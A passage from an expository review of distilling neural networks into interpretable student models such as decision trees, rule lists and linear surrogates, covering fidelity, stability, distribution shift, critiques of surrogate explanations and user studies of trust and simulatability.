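Cascading trees also performed better when Ding and colleagues reduced every test to a single feature, as Silva and colleagues had done. On CartPole, the scores of ordinary soft trees fell from 500 to about 40, while the smallest cascading tree scored 498. On the spacecraft task, the score of the 216-parameter tree fell to 7.

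The teachers in these imitation experiments were hand-written programs, so the results don't show how well cascading trees describe networks. Readers also have to understand the new features before the second tree makes sense, though this can be easy. In a CartPole tree trained without a teacher, both new features were roughly a weighted sum of the pole's angle and angular velocity, much like a known hand-written rule for the task. Ding and colleagues themselves doubt that distilled trees can explain a policy, because repeated runs on the same data gave noticeably different trees.

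### Growing and pruning policy trees

Another way to save nodes is to add them only where the student differs most from the teacher. Van Puyvelde, Zareh and Develder (2025), in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump Control through Asymmetric Differentiable Decision Trees*, distil a network that uses the hour, the indoor and outdoor temperatures, and the lowest comfortable temperature to choose among five power levels for a heat pump. They train the root first, then find the leaf whose action probabilities differ most from the teacher's and replace it with a new test, which they train only on the examples that reach it. They repeat this until the tree has a chosen number of nodes, so some branches grow much deeper than others.

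They compared these trees with full soft trees of 3, 7, 15 and 31 nodes over two weeks of simulated heating. Given enough nodes, the asymmetric trees earned rewards closer to the teacher's, and training was more stable because the upper tests stayed fixed. This also meant the root could no longer adapt to the tests below it, but the trade-off seems to have been worthwhile on this task.

In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) distil networks into hard trees with up to 1,024 leaves and then prune them. They run each tree on its task and count how often it visits each node. They then remove the least-visited nodes in batches, running the tree again after each batch. If the reward falls too far in one step, or below a fixed minimum, they restore the batch and try half of it at a time. They check the reward because a rarely visited node may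 handle an emergency.

On a spacecraft task with continuous controls, the network scored 262 and the original tree about 237. A version with 32 leaves scored 206, though scores varied widely between runs, and a version with 126 leaves scored only 164. The original trees did much worse on two simulated walking and running tasks. On one of them, the network scored 8,898 and the tree 5,023.

Pruning by reward doesn't measure whether the tree still acts like the network. On another version of the spacecraft task, the unpruned tree scored 233 and its teacher only 149, so the two must already have behaved differently in situations that affected the score. Ringer and Tokic measured readability only by the number of leaves, and they point out that a larger tree with clear features may be easier to understand than a smaller one.

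### Referring unfamiliar cases to the teacher

All these trees have to choose an action in every state, including states unlike any in their training data. *Teaching a Tree to Recover* (Ceder, Freitag and Åkesson, 2026) describes a tree that can refer such cases back to its teacher, the language model GPT-6 Luna. The tree supervises a simulated warehouse robot that sometimes gets stuck, for example when a parked vehicle blocks its route. Every two seconds, the tree receives a report on the robot and decides whether to replan the route, wait, call a human or take one of a few other actions.

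The tree starts empty and grows while the robot works. The system turns the model's answer to a new kind of report into a rule, such as "if the robot is moving and a fixed obstacle blocks the route, replan". If a later answer contradicts a rule, the system adds a condition to separate the two cases. It uses a rule only after the model has given the same answer in at least two episodes, and it sends every other report to the model. Over 200 training layouts, calls to the model fell from 1.8 per episode in the first 25 to 0.1 in the last 25.

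After an episode, the system also checks whether each action was necessary by rerunning the simulation without it and comparing the outcomes. One early rule made the robot wait for any pedestrian on its route. This appeared to work because pedestrians usually moved on, but the reruns showed that most of the waits were unnecessary or harmful, so the system removed the rule. With these checks, the robot handled an average of 198 of the 200 training layouts correctly, compared with 192 for distillation alone.

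On 20 new layouts, the finished trees handled an average of 18.3 correctly without calling the model, compared with 16.3 for the model alone and 18 for hand-written rules. The trees may have outperformed the model partly because they were faster. Their decisions took effect one control cycle after the report, while the model's took about eight. Ceder and colleagues tested the system only in simulation. The model also sometimes proposed rules that had already been retired. Because the system removes rules that don't help, the finished tree records which of the model's decisions worked. Understanding how the model itself behaves would also require seeing the discarded rules.

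## How well the student describes the network

Most student models are meant to match their teachers, and fidelity measures how often they do. Ceder and colleagues' tree is an exception, because it deliberately departs from its teacher where the teacher's decisions don't help. Frosst and Hinton report accuracy but not fidelity, because they wanted a tree to use in place of the network. Their accuracy figures still limit how often the tree and the network can have agreed.

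### What the 2017 accuracies imply

On the 10,000 test images of digits, the network made 79 errors and the distilled tree made 324. They disagree most if they never get the same image wrong. They then differ on 79 + 324 = 403 images and agree on 95.97%. They disagree least if the tree repeats all 79 of the network's mistakes, with the same wrong digit each time. The tree then makes 245 further errors of its own, and the two agree on 97.55%. In general, if the network's error rate is $e_N$ and the tree's is $e_T$, their agreement $A$ satisfies

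$$1 - (e_N + e_T) \;\le\; A \;\le\; 1 - |e_T - e_N|$$

The same calculation works for the trees that Frosst and Hinton trained on the true labels, which never saw the network's outputs:

| Tree | Accuracy | Lowest possible agreement | Highest possible agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, true labels | 94.45% | 93.66% | 95.24% |
| Digits, with teacher | 96.76% | 95.97% | 97.55% |
| Letter, true labels | 78.0% | 73.9% | 82.1% |
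| Letter, with teacher | 81.0% | 76.9% | 85.1% |

Most of the agreement on the digits comes from images that both models get right, so even a tree that had never seen the network's outputs agreed with it on at least 93.66% of the digits. Distillation increased that agreement by somewhere between 0.7 and 3.9 percentage points. On Letter, the possible ranges of agreement with and without distillation overlap, so distillation may not have increased agreement. The teacher for Letter was an ensemble, so even a tree that matched it perfectly would describe the combined output of several networks. The limits on agreement for Connect 4 can't be calculated because Frosst and Hinton don't give the network's accuracy.

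These ranges give very little information about the network's own mistakes, which a reader may most want explained. The 79 mistakes are less than 1% of the test images, so a student that labelled every image correctly would have a fidelity of 99.21% without reproducing a single mistake. The distilled tree could have repeated all 79 or none. Even an exact fidelity score might not show how many it repeated. If the tree and the network agreed on 96.76% of images, the middle of the range, the tree could have repeated as many as 39 of the mistakes, or it could have given a different wrong answer to all 79 images.

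A distilled tree may also fail to reproduce many of the network's mistakes. A network usually makes few mistakes on its training images, so the tree has few to copy, and the true labels in its targets train it towards the correct answers instead. Measuring fidelity on the network's mistakes alone, as *NN2Rules* does, would show how many the tree repeats.

### Whether a second tree would look the same

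If two trees match a network equally well but contain different tests, at most one can show how the network reaches its answers. Ding and colleagues looked for such differences by distilling soft trees several times from the same recordings of a hand-written program. On the spacecraft task, trees of depth 4 chose the program's action about 85% of the time, and this figure varied by only 0.4 percentage points across five runs. On a measure of the distance between trees' weights, where identical trees score 0, two distilled trees were 0.50 apart on average, while a distilled tree and a random one were 0.92 apart. On the pole-balancing task, the distances were 0.21 and 0.90.

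The distilled trees did not recover the structure of the spacecraft program, which can itself be written as a tree. Their average distance from the program was 0.84, only slightly less than their distance from random trees. The larger cascading trees were farther from the program (0.86) than from random trees (0.83).

Some of this distance may be harmless, because reversing the signs of a node's weights and bias and swapping its two branches changes the weights but not the predictions. Ding and colleagues' second comparison, of how important each feature was to three trees of depth 5, is therefore better evidence. The trees' accuracies ranged from 95.9% to 97.9%, but their feature importances differed considerably over the same recorded flight. One of the three ways of calculating importance used the slope of the tree's output, which such swaps don't affect.

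Hard trees are unstable for a different reason. The usual algorithm chooses one split at a time, so when two candidates are almost equally good, small differences in the data determine which one wins, and every split below it may change too. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, reduce this problem by having the teacher label as many artificial examples as each split needs. They make the examples by adding small random changes to real ones. At each node, they compare the best split with its rivals by Gini index, a measure of how mixed the classes are after the split. They accept the best split only if a fresh set of examples would probably lead to the same choice. For two splits with scores $\hat g_1$ and $\hat g_2$ on $n$ examples, this requires

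$$|\hat g_1 - \hat g_2| \;>\; Z_\alpha \sqrt{\frac{2\hat\sigma^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat\sigma^2$ measures how much the difference in scores varies, and $Z_\alpha$ depends on how much risk the designer will accept that fresh examples would lead to a different choice (1.28 for a risk of 10%). The 2 appears because the current examples and the fresh ones both vary. If the gap is too small, the method generates more examples. Reducing the risk from 30% to 10% takes about six times as many examples.

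Zhou and colleagues distilled a random forest of 100 trees into a five-level tree, repeating the process 100 times. The tree's structure varied between repetitions when they used at most 10,000 examples per node, but was always the same when they used up to a million. The trees agreed with the forest about 95% of the time, and the extra examples did not noticeably improve this, so the stable trees could not have been identified from their fidelity scores.

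A stable tree was harder to obtain from real data. Zhou and colleagues used data on 836 patients to distill a forest that diagnoses severe depression from 88 questions into a single tree. Even with up to 500,000 examples per split, the most common tree structure appeared in only 86 of 100 attempts. That tree needs at most five answers from a patient, and its diagnosis matches the forest's in 90% of cases. A further test showed that the forest's predictions still varied within the tree's leaves by more than chance would explain, so a stable tree of this size leaves out part of what the forest learned. This test relies on statistical results about forests, and few such results exist for other kinds of teacher.

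Lu and Lee (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation Decision Tree for Unravelling Black-Box Machine Learning Models*, prove that the split their method chooses converges to the best one as the number of artificial examples grows. The proof assumes that there is a single best split and that the examples are spread uniformly over the range of the data. Because real samples are finite, the method repeats each choice about 100 times with fresh examples and keeps the most common result. In a test with two features, eight of the nine main splits used the same feature in every repetition, and the ninth used the same feature in 97% of them.

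Uniform sampling produces many examples unlike any real case. When Lu and Lee distilled a model of Boston house prices, two branches of the tree contained no real houses, so those branches describe the model's predictions for houses that may not exist.

Both methods hold the teacher fixed, so they don't show whether retraining the teacher would lead to a different tree. Zhou and colleagues leave that question for future work. Lu and Lee compared two different teachers on the Boston data. The tree distilled from a random forest relied most on the neighbourhood's social status, the number of rooms and air pollution, while the one distilled from a support vector machine relied on social status, crime and the number of rooms. The trees may differ because the teachers use different features, not because the method is unstable. Lu and Lee regard both trees as valid and suggest that an estate consultant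 might choose the one that addresses a client's concerns. Choosing a tree this way may help a client think about houses, but it would be a poor way to find out how either model works.

### New kinds of input

A test set normally comes from the same source as the training data, so high fidelity on it doesn't show that the student and the network will agree on data from other sources. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) compares small transformers with simplified versions of themselves. Unlike students trained from scratch, these versions keep almost all of the original network and change only one attention step, which determines how much each earlier symbol affects the next prediction.

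In the main experiment, the networks learned to close brackets in sequences with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. To simplify a network, Friedman and colleagues recorded the vectors that its attention step compares and reduced them to a few dimensions. With only four dimensions, the simplified network made almost exactly the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns of brackets. On new patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified version often gave different answers, so someone who studied only the simplified version would have underestimated how well the original handles new patterns.

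Another simplification would have led to the opposite mistake, making the network look more reliable than it was. Friedman and colleagues made the attention step use only its highest-scoring symbol instead of blending several. This version stayed faithful to the network on new patterns, but not on sequences nested more deeply than any in the training data. The network was right on about 75% of those, and the simplified version did slightly better.

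The reduced vectors seem to have kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, and lost finer distinctions. The coarse information was enough for familiar sequences. If that explanation is right, a good score on ordinary test data can hide the loss of details that matter in unusual cases.

Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in larger networks trained to continue Java code. The simplified versions matched the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest for predictions that repeat a word from earlier in the code. In the worst case, simplifying one attention component cut agreement on such words to 75% in Java and 61% in another language. They found no clear gap on Java code with deeper nesting, perhaps because other clues in human-written code help predict the brackets. All these networks were small by current standards,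 so the effect may differ in size in larger ones.

Eshbaugh later tested an ordinary linear student under a similar shift. The network predicted Californian house prices and was trained only on the middle 80% of the income range. Within that range, the student reproduced about 65% of the variation in the network's predictions, and its typical error in predicting prices was 0.72, against the network's 0.52. For the lowest-income tenth, fidelity fell to 29%. For the highest-income tenth, fidelity stayed at about 65%, so it did not reveal that the network had become less accurate than the student, with a typical error of 0.93 against 0.84.

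*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites other work in which explanations based on a network's internal parts, including circuits and sparse autoencoders, often failed to carry over to new data. When a student controls a machine, its own mistakes also lead it into unfamiliar states. The remedy in all these cases is to measure fidelity on the kinds of input people intend to draw conclusions about. A bank that wants to know how its network would treat applicants in a recession can't rely on a student tested only on applications from good years.

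### What a fidelity score leaves out

Fidelity measures how well a student reproduces all of a network's behaviour, whether or not that behaviour contributes to accuracy. In Eshbaugh's insurance example, a linear student reproduced 92% of the variation in a network's predictions but none of the network's advantage over a linear model. No linear student could reproduce that advantage, however faithful it was, because it cannot predict costs better than the best possible linear model. Similarly, an additive student cannot reproduce an advantage that comes from interactions between inputs.

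More surprisingly, the student did worse than a linear model fitted directly to the costs, with an $R^2$ of 0.67 against 0.78. With least-squares fits on the same large dataset, this could happen only if the network's errors followed a linear pattern that accounted for 0.11 of the variation in costs, out of the 0.13 that the network failed to predict. A linear correction would then raise the network's $R^2$ from 0.87 to about 0.98, which seems too high for medical bills. Some of the gap probably comes from a small test set or from how Eshbaugh fitted the models. Whatever the cause, a student can reproduce most of what a network does and still lose the accuracy that was the reason for using the network.

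*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a more general problem, which is that interpretability methods can find seemingly meaningful patterns in a network that has learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it tested many locations without correcting for chance. In one of the paper's demonstrations with neural networks, a language model with random weights processed 300 sentences from film reviews. Some of its activations still correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple classifier could use the activations to predict this better than chance.

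The paper therefore proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. A researcher first chooses a set of questions about the network, with a distribution $\mu$ that sets how often each one counts. The researcher also chooses a class of possible explanations $\mathcal{E}$ and a measure of error $D$. The error of an explanation $e$ is then

$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q\sim\mu}\big[D(\text{network's answer to } q,\; e\text{'s answer to } q)\big]$$

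For a distilled tree, each question is "which class does the network assign to this image?" The error is 1 if the tree assigns a different class and 0 otherwise, and fidelity is one minus the error. None of these questions concerns the network's intermediate steps, so high fidelity can't support claims about those steps.

If several different explanations have the same lowest error, the evidence cannot show which is right. The paper calls such a task non-identifiable and recommends reporting all the equally good explanations. Ding and colleagues' soft trees illustrate the problem, although their scores were similar rather than equal. Asking fewer kinds of question never helps, because every explanation that answered the larger set perfectly also answers the smaller one. Researchers can try to narrow the group by asking more questions, such as what happens when they change part of the network,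 or by allowing fewer kinds of explanation. Preferring simple trees limits the explanations allowed, but two equally simple trees may remain.

The paper also recommends that researchers report how uncertain an explanation is and compare it with a baseline. For a distilled tree, one baseline would be a tree of the same size trained on the true labels. If that tree's filters look just as sensible, the appearance of the distilled tree's filters is no evidence about the network. Another baseline would be a tree distilled from a network with random weights. Such comparisons need not take much computation, because 20 random versions are enough to reach the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The paper exempts studies of what people understand and exploratory work meant to find ideas to test later.

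### Simplicity, fidelity and coverage

If a small student isn't faithful enough, its designer can make it larger or have it describe a narrower range of inputs. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, call the range of inputs a student describes its coverage. Reducing coverage generally allows a student of the same size to be more faithful, or a smaller one to be equally faithful, but an explanation that covers almost no inputs is useless even if it fits them well.

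Their experiments show how much the choice of coverage can affect an explanation. They trained a network to separate two interlocking crescents of points, picked one point, and fitted linear students to the network's outputs within circles of different sizes around it. Fidelity generally fell as the circles grew. The weight on the first feature was positive in the largest circle and negative in the smaller ones. A reader asking whether raising that feature makes the predicted class more likely would therefore get opposite answers depending on the circle, though each would be a reasonable summary of its own region.

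Poyiadzi and colleagues recommend looking at a range of sizes instead of choosing one in advance. At each size, they also fitted 500 students to different random samples to see how much the weights varied. Readers can put more trust in a weight that keeps its sign over a wide range of sizes and samples. The experiments used small, mostly artificial datasets, and filling a region takes far more points when there are many features.

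A designer might instead want a guarantee that the student and the teacher agree on every possible input, but testing can't provide one. If a student agreed with its teacher on all of 10,000 randomly chosen cases, one could be 95% confident that they disagree on less than about 0.03% of similar cases, but this bound wouldn't apply to other kinds of input.

Proving exact agreement can be very hard. Vidal and Ferry explain that an algorithm can efficiently check whether two decision trees are equivalent by comparing their leaves. If an ensemble of trees replaces one of them, the problem becomes NP-hard. For small ensembles, a method that Vidal and Schiffer published in 2020 can still find the smallest single tree that gives identical predictions. Chang and colleagues convert networks into trees that are also guaranteed to give identical predictions, but these trees can be enormous.

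Vidal and Ferry also describe a method other researchers use to search for disagreements when removing trees from an ensemble. An optimisation program looks for any input on which the smaller ensemble and the original give different answers. If it finds one, it adds that input as a constraint and adjusts the smaller ensemble. When it can prove that no such input remains, the two are equivalent. More recent versions allow a smaller model by requiring agreement only on inputs that resemble real data, or only where the original's confidence is high. These versions also give up coverage for simplicity, but they still guarantee exact agreement on the inputs they cover.

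### Rudin's objection

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people should use interpretable models for important decisions whenever possible, rather than explain opaque ones afterwards. According to Vidal and Ferry, she also warned that approximate students add another layer of opacity and possible error. Her argument implies that a simple student should replace the network if the two match everywhere. Otherwise, the student's explanations will sometimes be wrong, and the people who rely on them may not know when.

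The objection doesn't apply to a student that replaces the network, since this is what Rudin recommends. Frosst and Hinton's tree makes the decisions itself, so its explanations can't misrepresent another model. It also matters less that a second tree might look different. Zhou and colleagues point out that a tree that makes the predictions can reasonably serve as their explanation, even if chance partly determined its structure. However, the tree is less accurate than the network. Vidal and Ferry note that many models often perform almost equally well on the same task, and a simple one may be among them, so it is worth training a simple model directly on the data before accepting either the network or a less accurate student.

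Sometimes a network will stay in use whatever an explanation shows, because it is more accurate or because the person studying it can't replace it. An auditor can then use an imperfect student to find things to check, as Tan and colleagues did with their credit network. The student's errors will lead to some wasted checks but do little other harm, as long as nobody treats its curves as findings. The greater danger is that the auditor may never look for a fault the student doesn't show, so a student that shows no faults is only weak evidence that the network has none.

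Rudin's objection is strongest when a student supplies the reasons for the network's decision. Suppose a bank's network refuses a loan, and a tree distilled from it also refuses, on a path that tests whether debts are above £10,000. The bank can avoid some wrong explanations by running both models and withholding the explanation when they disagree. But agreement on the refusal doesn't show that debts mattered to the network. If the applicant reduces them to £9,000, the tree may approve the loan while the network refuses it again. The bank should at least run the network on the changed application before advising the applicant to reduce their debts, and if it can do that for every applicant, it may not need the tree.

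The dilemma also depends on a faithful student being simple enough to use. A tree that matches its network exactly but has a million leaves is no easier to read than the network. It can still be useful for verification, as in Chang and colleagues' work.

An interpretable model can also replace only part of the network. Vidal and Ferry describe hybrid models in which a short list of rules handles some inputs and an opaque model handles the rest. The rules are the real reasons for the decisions they make, and designers can measure what share of cases they cover. For the remaining cases, people know they have no explanation.

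## What people can do with a student model

The number of parameters, tests or leaves in a student model is a useful measure of readability only if people find smaller models easier to use. A few studies have checked this by giving people models to work with.

### Working through a model by hand

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, calls a model simulatable if a person can take an input and the model's parameters and work through every step of the prediction in a reasonable time. Simulatability could depend on the size of the whole model or on the work needed for one prediction. A full ten-level tree has 1,023 tests but uses only ten of them for each prediction. A network with four inputs, one hidden layer of four units and two outputs has only 30 weights and biases, but every prediction uses them all, in 24 multiplications and about as many additions. The tree takes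 less work per prediction, but the network is much quicker to read in full. Lipton therefore argues that no type of model is interpretable in itself, and that a deep tree can be less transparent than a compact network. However, someone who has read all 30 of the network's numbers may have little idea what they do together.

*Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) compares how well people can work through a model's prediction with the number of operations it takes. Participants did best with decision trees. They consistently failed with the largest networks, which suggests that people may struggle beyond about 100 operations. No other type of model in the study was that large, so something else about networks may have caused the failures.

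By this measure, soft trees are very hard to simulate. Following one path through Frosst and Hinton's digit tree takes about 12,500 multiplications and additions, or roughly 2,400 if the reader skips the blank pixels. Even with only ten pixels per test, the path would take 160. The single rule left in Moayyedi and Yang's bridge tree takes five operations, including the final comparison. For images, people would look at the filters instead of doing this arithmetic.

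### Scoring students without human subjects

User studies are expensive, so Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, replace them with two measurements based on Lipton's distinction. They distil networks that play games and control simulated machines into linear models, ordinary trees, oblique trees and small networks, then translate each student into a plain Python program that performs one operation at a time. They use the program's running time per decision as a proxy for the effort of simulating one prediction, and its size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole model.

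Unfolding translates a student model into code in which each step of its calculation is written out. For example, a linear controller for the MountainCar task becomes three lines that calculate a number for each action from the car's position and velocity, followed by comparisons that find the highest number. Without unfolding, a software library hides these steps behind a single command. When students were compared without unfolding, those of the same type got almost the same scores even when their numbers of parameters were very different.

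After unfolding, trees ran faster than networks, but networks could be smaller than trees with a similar number of parameters. This fits Lipton's argument that which model is better depends on which kind of simulation matters. No type of student was best on every task. A small network gave the best balance of reward and readability for landing a spacecraft, and a tree did so for Pong.

Kohler and colleagues note that their measurements of program speed and size agree with earlier user studies, in which people found trees easier to understand than models built from equations. The agreement covers only broad rankings, and they tested no participants of their own. A Python program multiplies two numbers about as fast as it compares them, but people take longer to multiply. Meaningful feature names help the reader but make a program larger. The study also did not test sparse models. A program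 can leave out zero-weight terms, so sparsity would improve both scores whether or not it helped anyone understand the model.

### Trees and rule lists as decision aids

Silva and colleagues asked 15 people to predict the actions of three controllers for balancing a pole on a cart: a decision tree, a rule list (a tree in which one branch of every test leads straight to an action) and a simplified neural network. Each participant worked out the action for five situations with each controller, then rated statements such as "The model's logic is easy to follow" on a seven-point scale. Silva and colleagues also timed them.

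Participants rated the tree and the list significantly higher than the network (*t* = 6.02 and 4.24) and finished significantly faster with them. The effects were large. The reported test statistics imply that the type of model accounted for about 58% of the variation in ratings, after allowing for differences between participants. They also imply that the models ranked similarly by speed across participants, with a score of 0.87 on a scale where 1 means the ranking was the same for everyone. The paper does not report how many predictions were correct, so the study shows that people found the tree and the list quicker and more pleasant to use, but not that they understood them better.

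The study provides little evidence about soft trees, because Silva and colleagues had already converted the tree and the list to hard tests of one feature each. They had also simplified the network by making its weights binary and removing its activation functions. A network without activation functions only computes weighted sums, so the study effectively compared tests of single features with weighted sums of several. A node in an ordinary soft tree also computes a weighted sum. If the result applies to soft trees at all, it suggests that people would find them slow to work through. After the study, participants saw the full network and consistently said they would have given up if asked to use it.

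### Curves compared with trees

Tan and colleagues compared several student models distilled from their neural network for predicting bicycle-rental demand. Their 50 participants were doctoral students in scientific and technical subjects or graduates who had taken a machine-learning course. Each participant saw one student model and answered six questions about it. For example, they had to rank the features by importance, describe how demand depends on the hour, and calculate how the prediction for 11 o'clock changes when the temperature rises from 15 to 20. For the last question, they had to find an error in the data, which showed low demand in spring and high demand in winter.

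The table shows the share of participants who succeeded at each task. More than one rule could apply to the same case.

| Task | Additive, 5 features | Tree, depth 4 | Additive, 2 features | Tree, depth 2 | Linear, 2 features | Five rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked the top two features | 75% | 58% | 100% | 86% | 83% | 0% |
| Ranked all five features | 45% | 0% | – | – | – | 0% |
| Noticed the daily peaks | 75% | 0% | 57% | 0% | 0% | 67% |
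| Calculated the change | 33% | 25% | 14% | 100% | 83% | 0% |
| Found the data error | 33% | 8% | – | – | – | 0% |
| Average time (minutes) | 11.7 | 17.5 | 7.2 | 6.2 | 5.2 | 14.9 |

The clearest difference was in whether people noticed that demand peaks in the morning and again later in the day. Judging from the percentages, about 12 people saw each of the first two students. Nine of those who saw the curves described the peaks, but nobody who saw the tree did. A gap this large would arise by chance about once in 3,000 studies. Most people who saw the tree described a single rise and fall over the day, probably because its tests of the hour were spread over several branches.

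The other differences between these two student models are less certain. Only four people found the data error with the curves and one with the tree, and completion times varied widely. Tan and colleagues report no significance tests. They also scored the ranking task against the students' own order of importance, so it measures how well people read a student, not whether they learned what matters to the network.

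The curves were worse for exact calculations. Two-thirds of the people with the five-feature additive student miscalculated the effect of a warmer day. Everyone with the small tree got it right, perhaps because a tree shows its predictions as numbers, while a reader has to estimate the height of a curve. A larger tree lost this advantage. At depth 4, only a quarter of participants calculated the change correctly, and participants took nearly three times as long on average to complete the whole study as they did at depth 2.

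The linear student shows how an easy explanation can mislead. People finished fastest with it, and most calculated the change correctly, but all of them described demand as rising with the hour. That description is true of the student but false of the network, so they would wrongly expect the network to predict more rentals at 11 p.m. than at 8 a.m. at the same temperature.

According to the paper's abstract, explanations with interactions, such as trees, tend to be more accurate than additive ones, but practitioners made better use of the additive ones. However, the trees in the user study were not more accurate. The depth-4 tree predicted rentals with an error of 1.16, compared with 1.07 for the five-feature additive student. Tan and colleagues chose that tree because it was the largest that would print legibly on one sheet of paper. Even without a size limit, trees were more accurate than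 additive students on only two of the paper's five datasets. The study therefore supports using curves to show patterns, but it is not evidence that people do better with a less accurate explanation.

### A tree with unnamed features

People can also trace a tree correctly without knowing what its tests mean. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) distil a network that plays the video game *Ms. Pac-Man* into a tree that tests 16 numbers, which a neural network calculates from the screen. They acknowledge that these numbers have no explicit meaning. They use a language model to explain the tree's decisions in words, but its explanation of one move is only that feature 13 was above its threshold and features 7 and 11 were below theirs.

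Qian and colleagues asked 50 people to work out the tree's action in each of four game situations, and then to rate their trust in the tree on a five-point scale. They conclude that their method preserves human comprehension and trust. But anyone who can compare two numbers can do this task, even without understanding how the tree plays. Lipton distinguishes simulatability from decomposability, which requires every part of a model to have an intuitive meaning. He points out that a model with anonymous features is not decomposable.

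It's also unclear which tree the participants used. The study's questions give values for features 2, 4 and 12, mostly in the thousands, while the tree in the paper begins by testing whether feature 13 is above 0.81. The questions match an older tree, which Qian and Zhao describe in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025). That tree tests features 12, 4 and 2 against thresholds of about 14,173, 2,305 and 6,695, and they fitted it to only 36 game situations. If participants used it, their ratings aren't evidence about the newer tree, which learned from every situation recorded over 1,000 games.

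Qian and colleagues cut even the newer tree to three levels in the paper to make it legible, but they measure the performance of the full tree. Someone could therefore trace the printed tree correctly and still get a different action from the one the full tree would take.

### Trust and judgement

Trust in a model helps people only if they rely on it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan et al., 2018) tested this in experiments with 3,800 participants. The models made identical predictions and differed only in how many features they used and whether participants could see how they worked. These models were not distilled students, but they let the researchers separate the effect of readability from that of accuracy.

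People who saw the workings of a model with few features were better at predicting its output, but no better at following its advice when that would have helped them. People who could see a model's workings were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to deal with. Being able to predict a model's output is therefore weak evidence that someone will use the model well.

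*Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) suggests that people tolerate a model's errors more readily when its process seems transparent and open to their participation. In its game-based experiment, interactive explanations made people more satisfied, although they sometimes took more mental effort. That tolerance might be harmless in someone using a film recommender, but it would be a serious problem in an auditor, whose job is to find errors.

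*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes another user study in which trust did not lead to more accurate final decisions. It also cites a survey that found user studies of explanations often give inconsistent results for trust, usability, understanding and performance. High trust ratings for a distilled tree are therefore no substitute for testing people's decisions.

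Another risk of a distilled student is that people may trust the network because the student looks sensible. In the studies by Silva, Tan, Qian and their colleagues, participants answered questions about the model in front of them, not about what the original network would do. In a more direct test, people would study the student and then predict the network's output on new cases, including some where the two models disagree.
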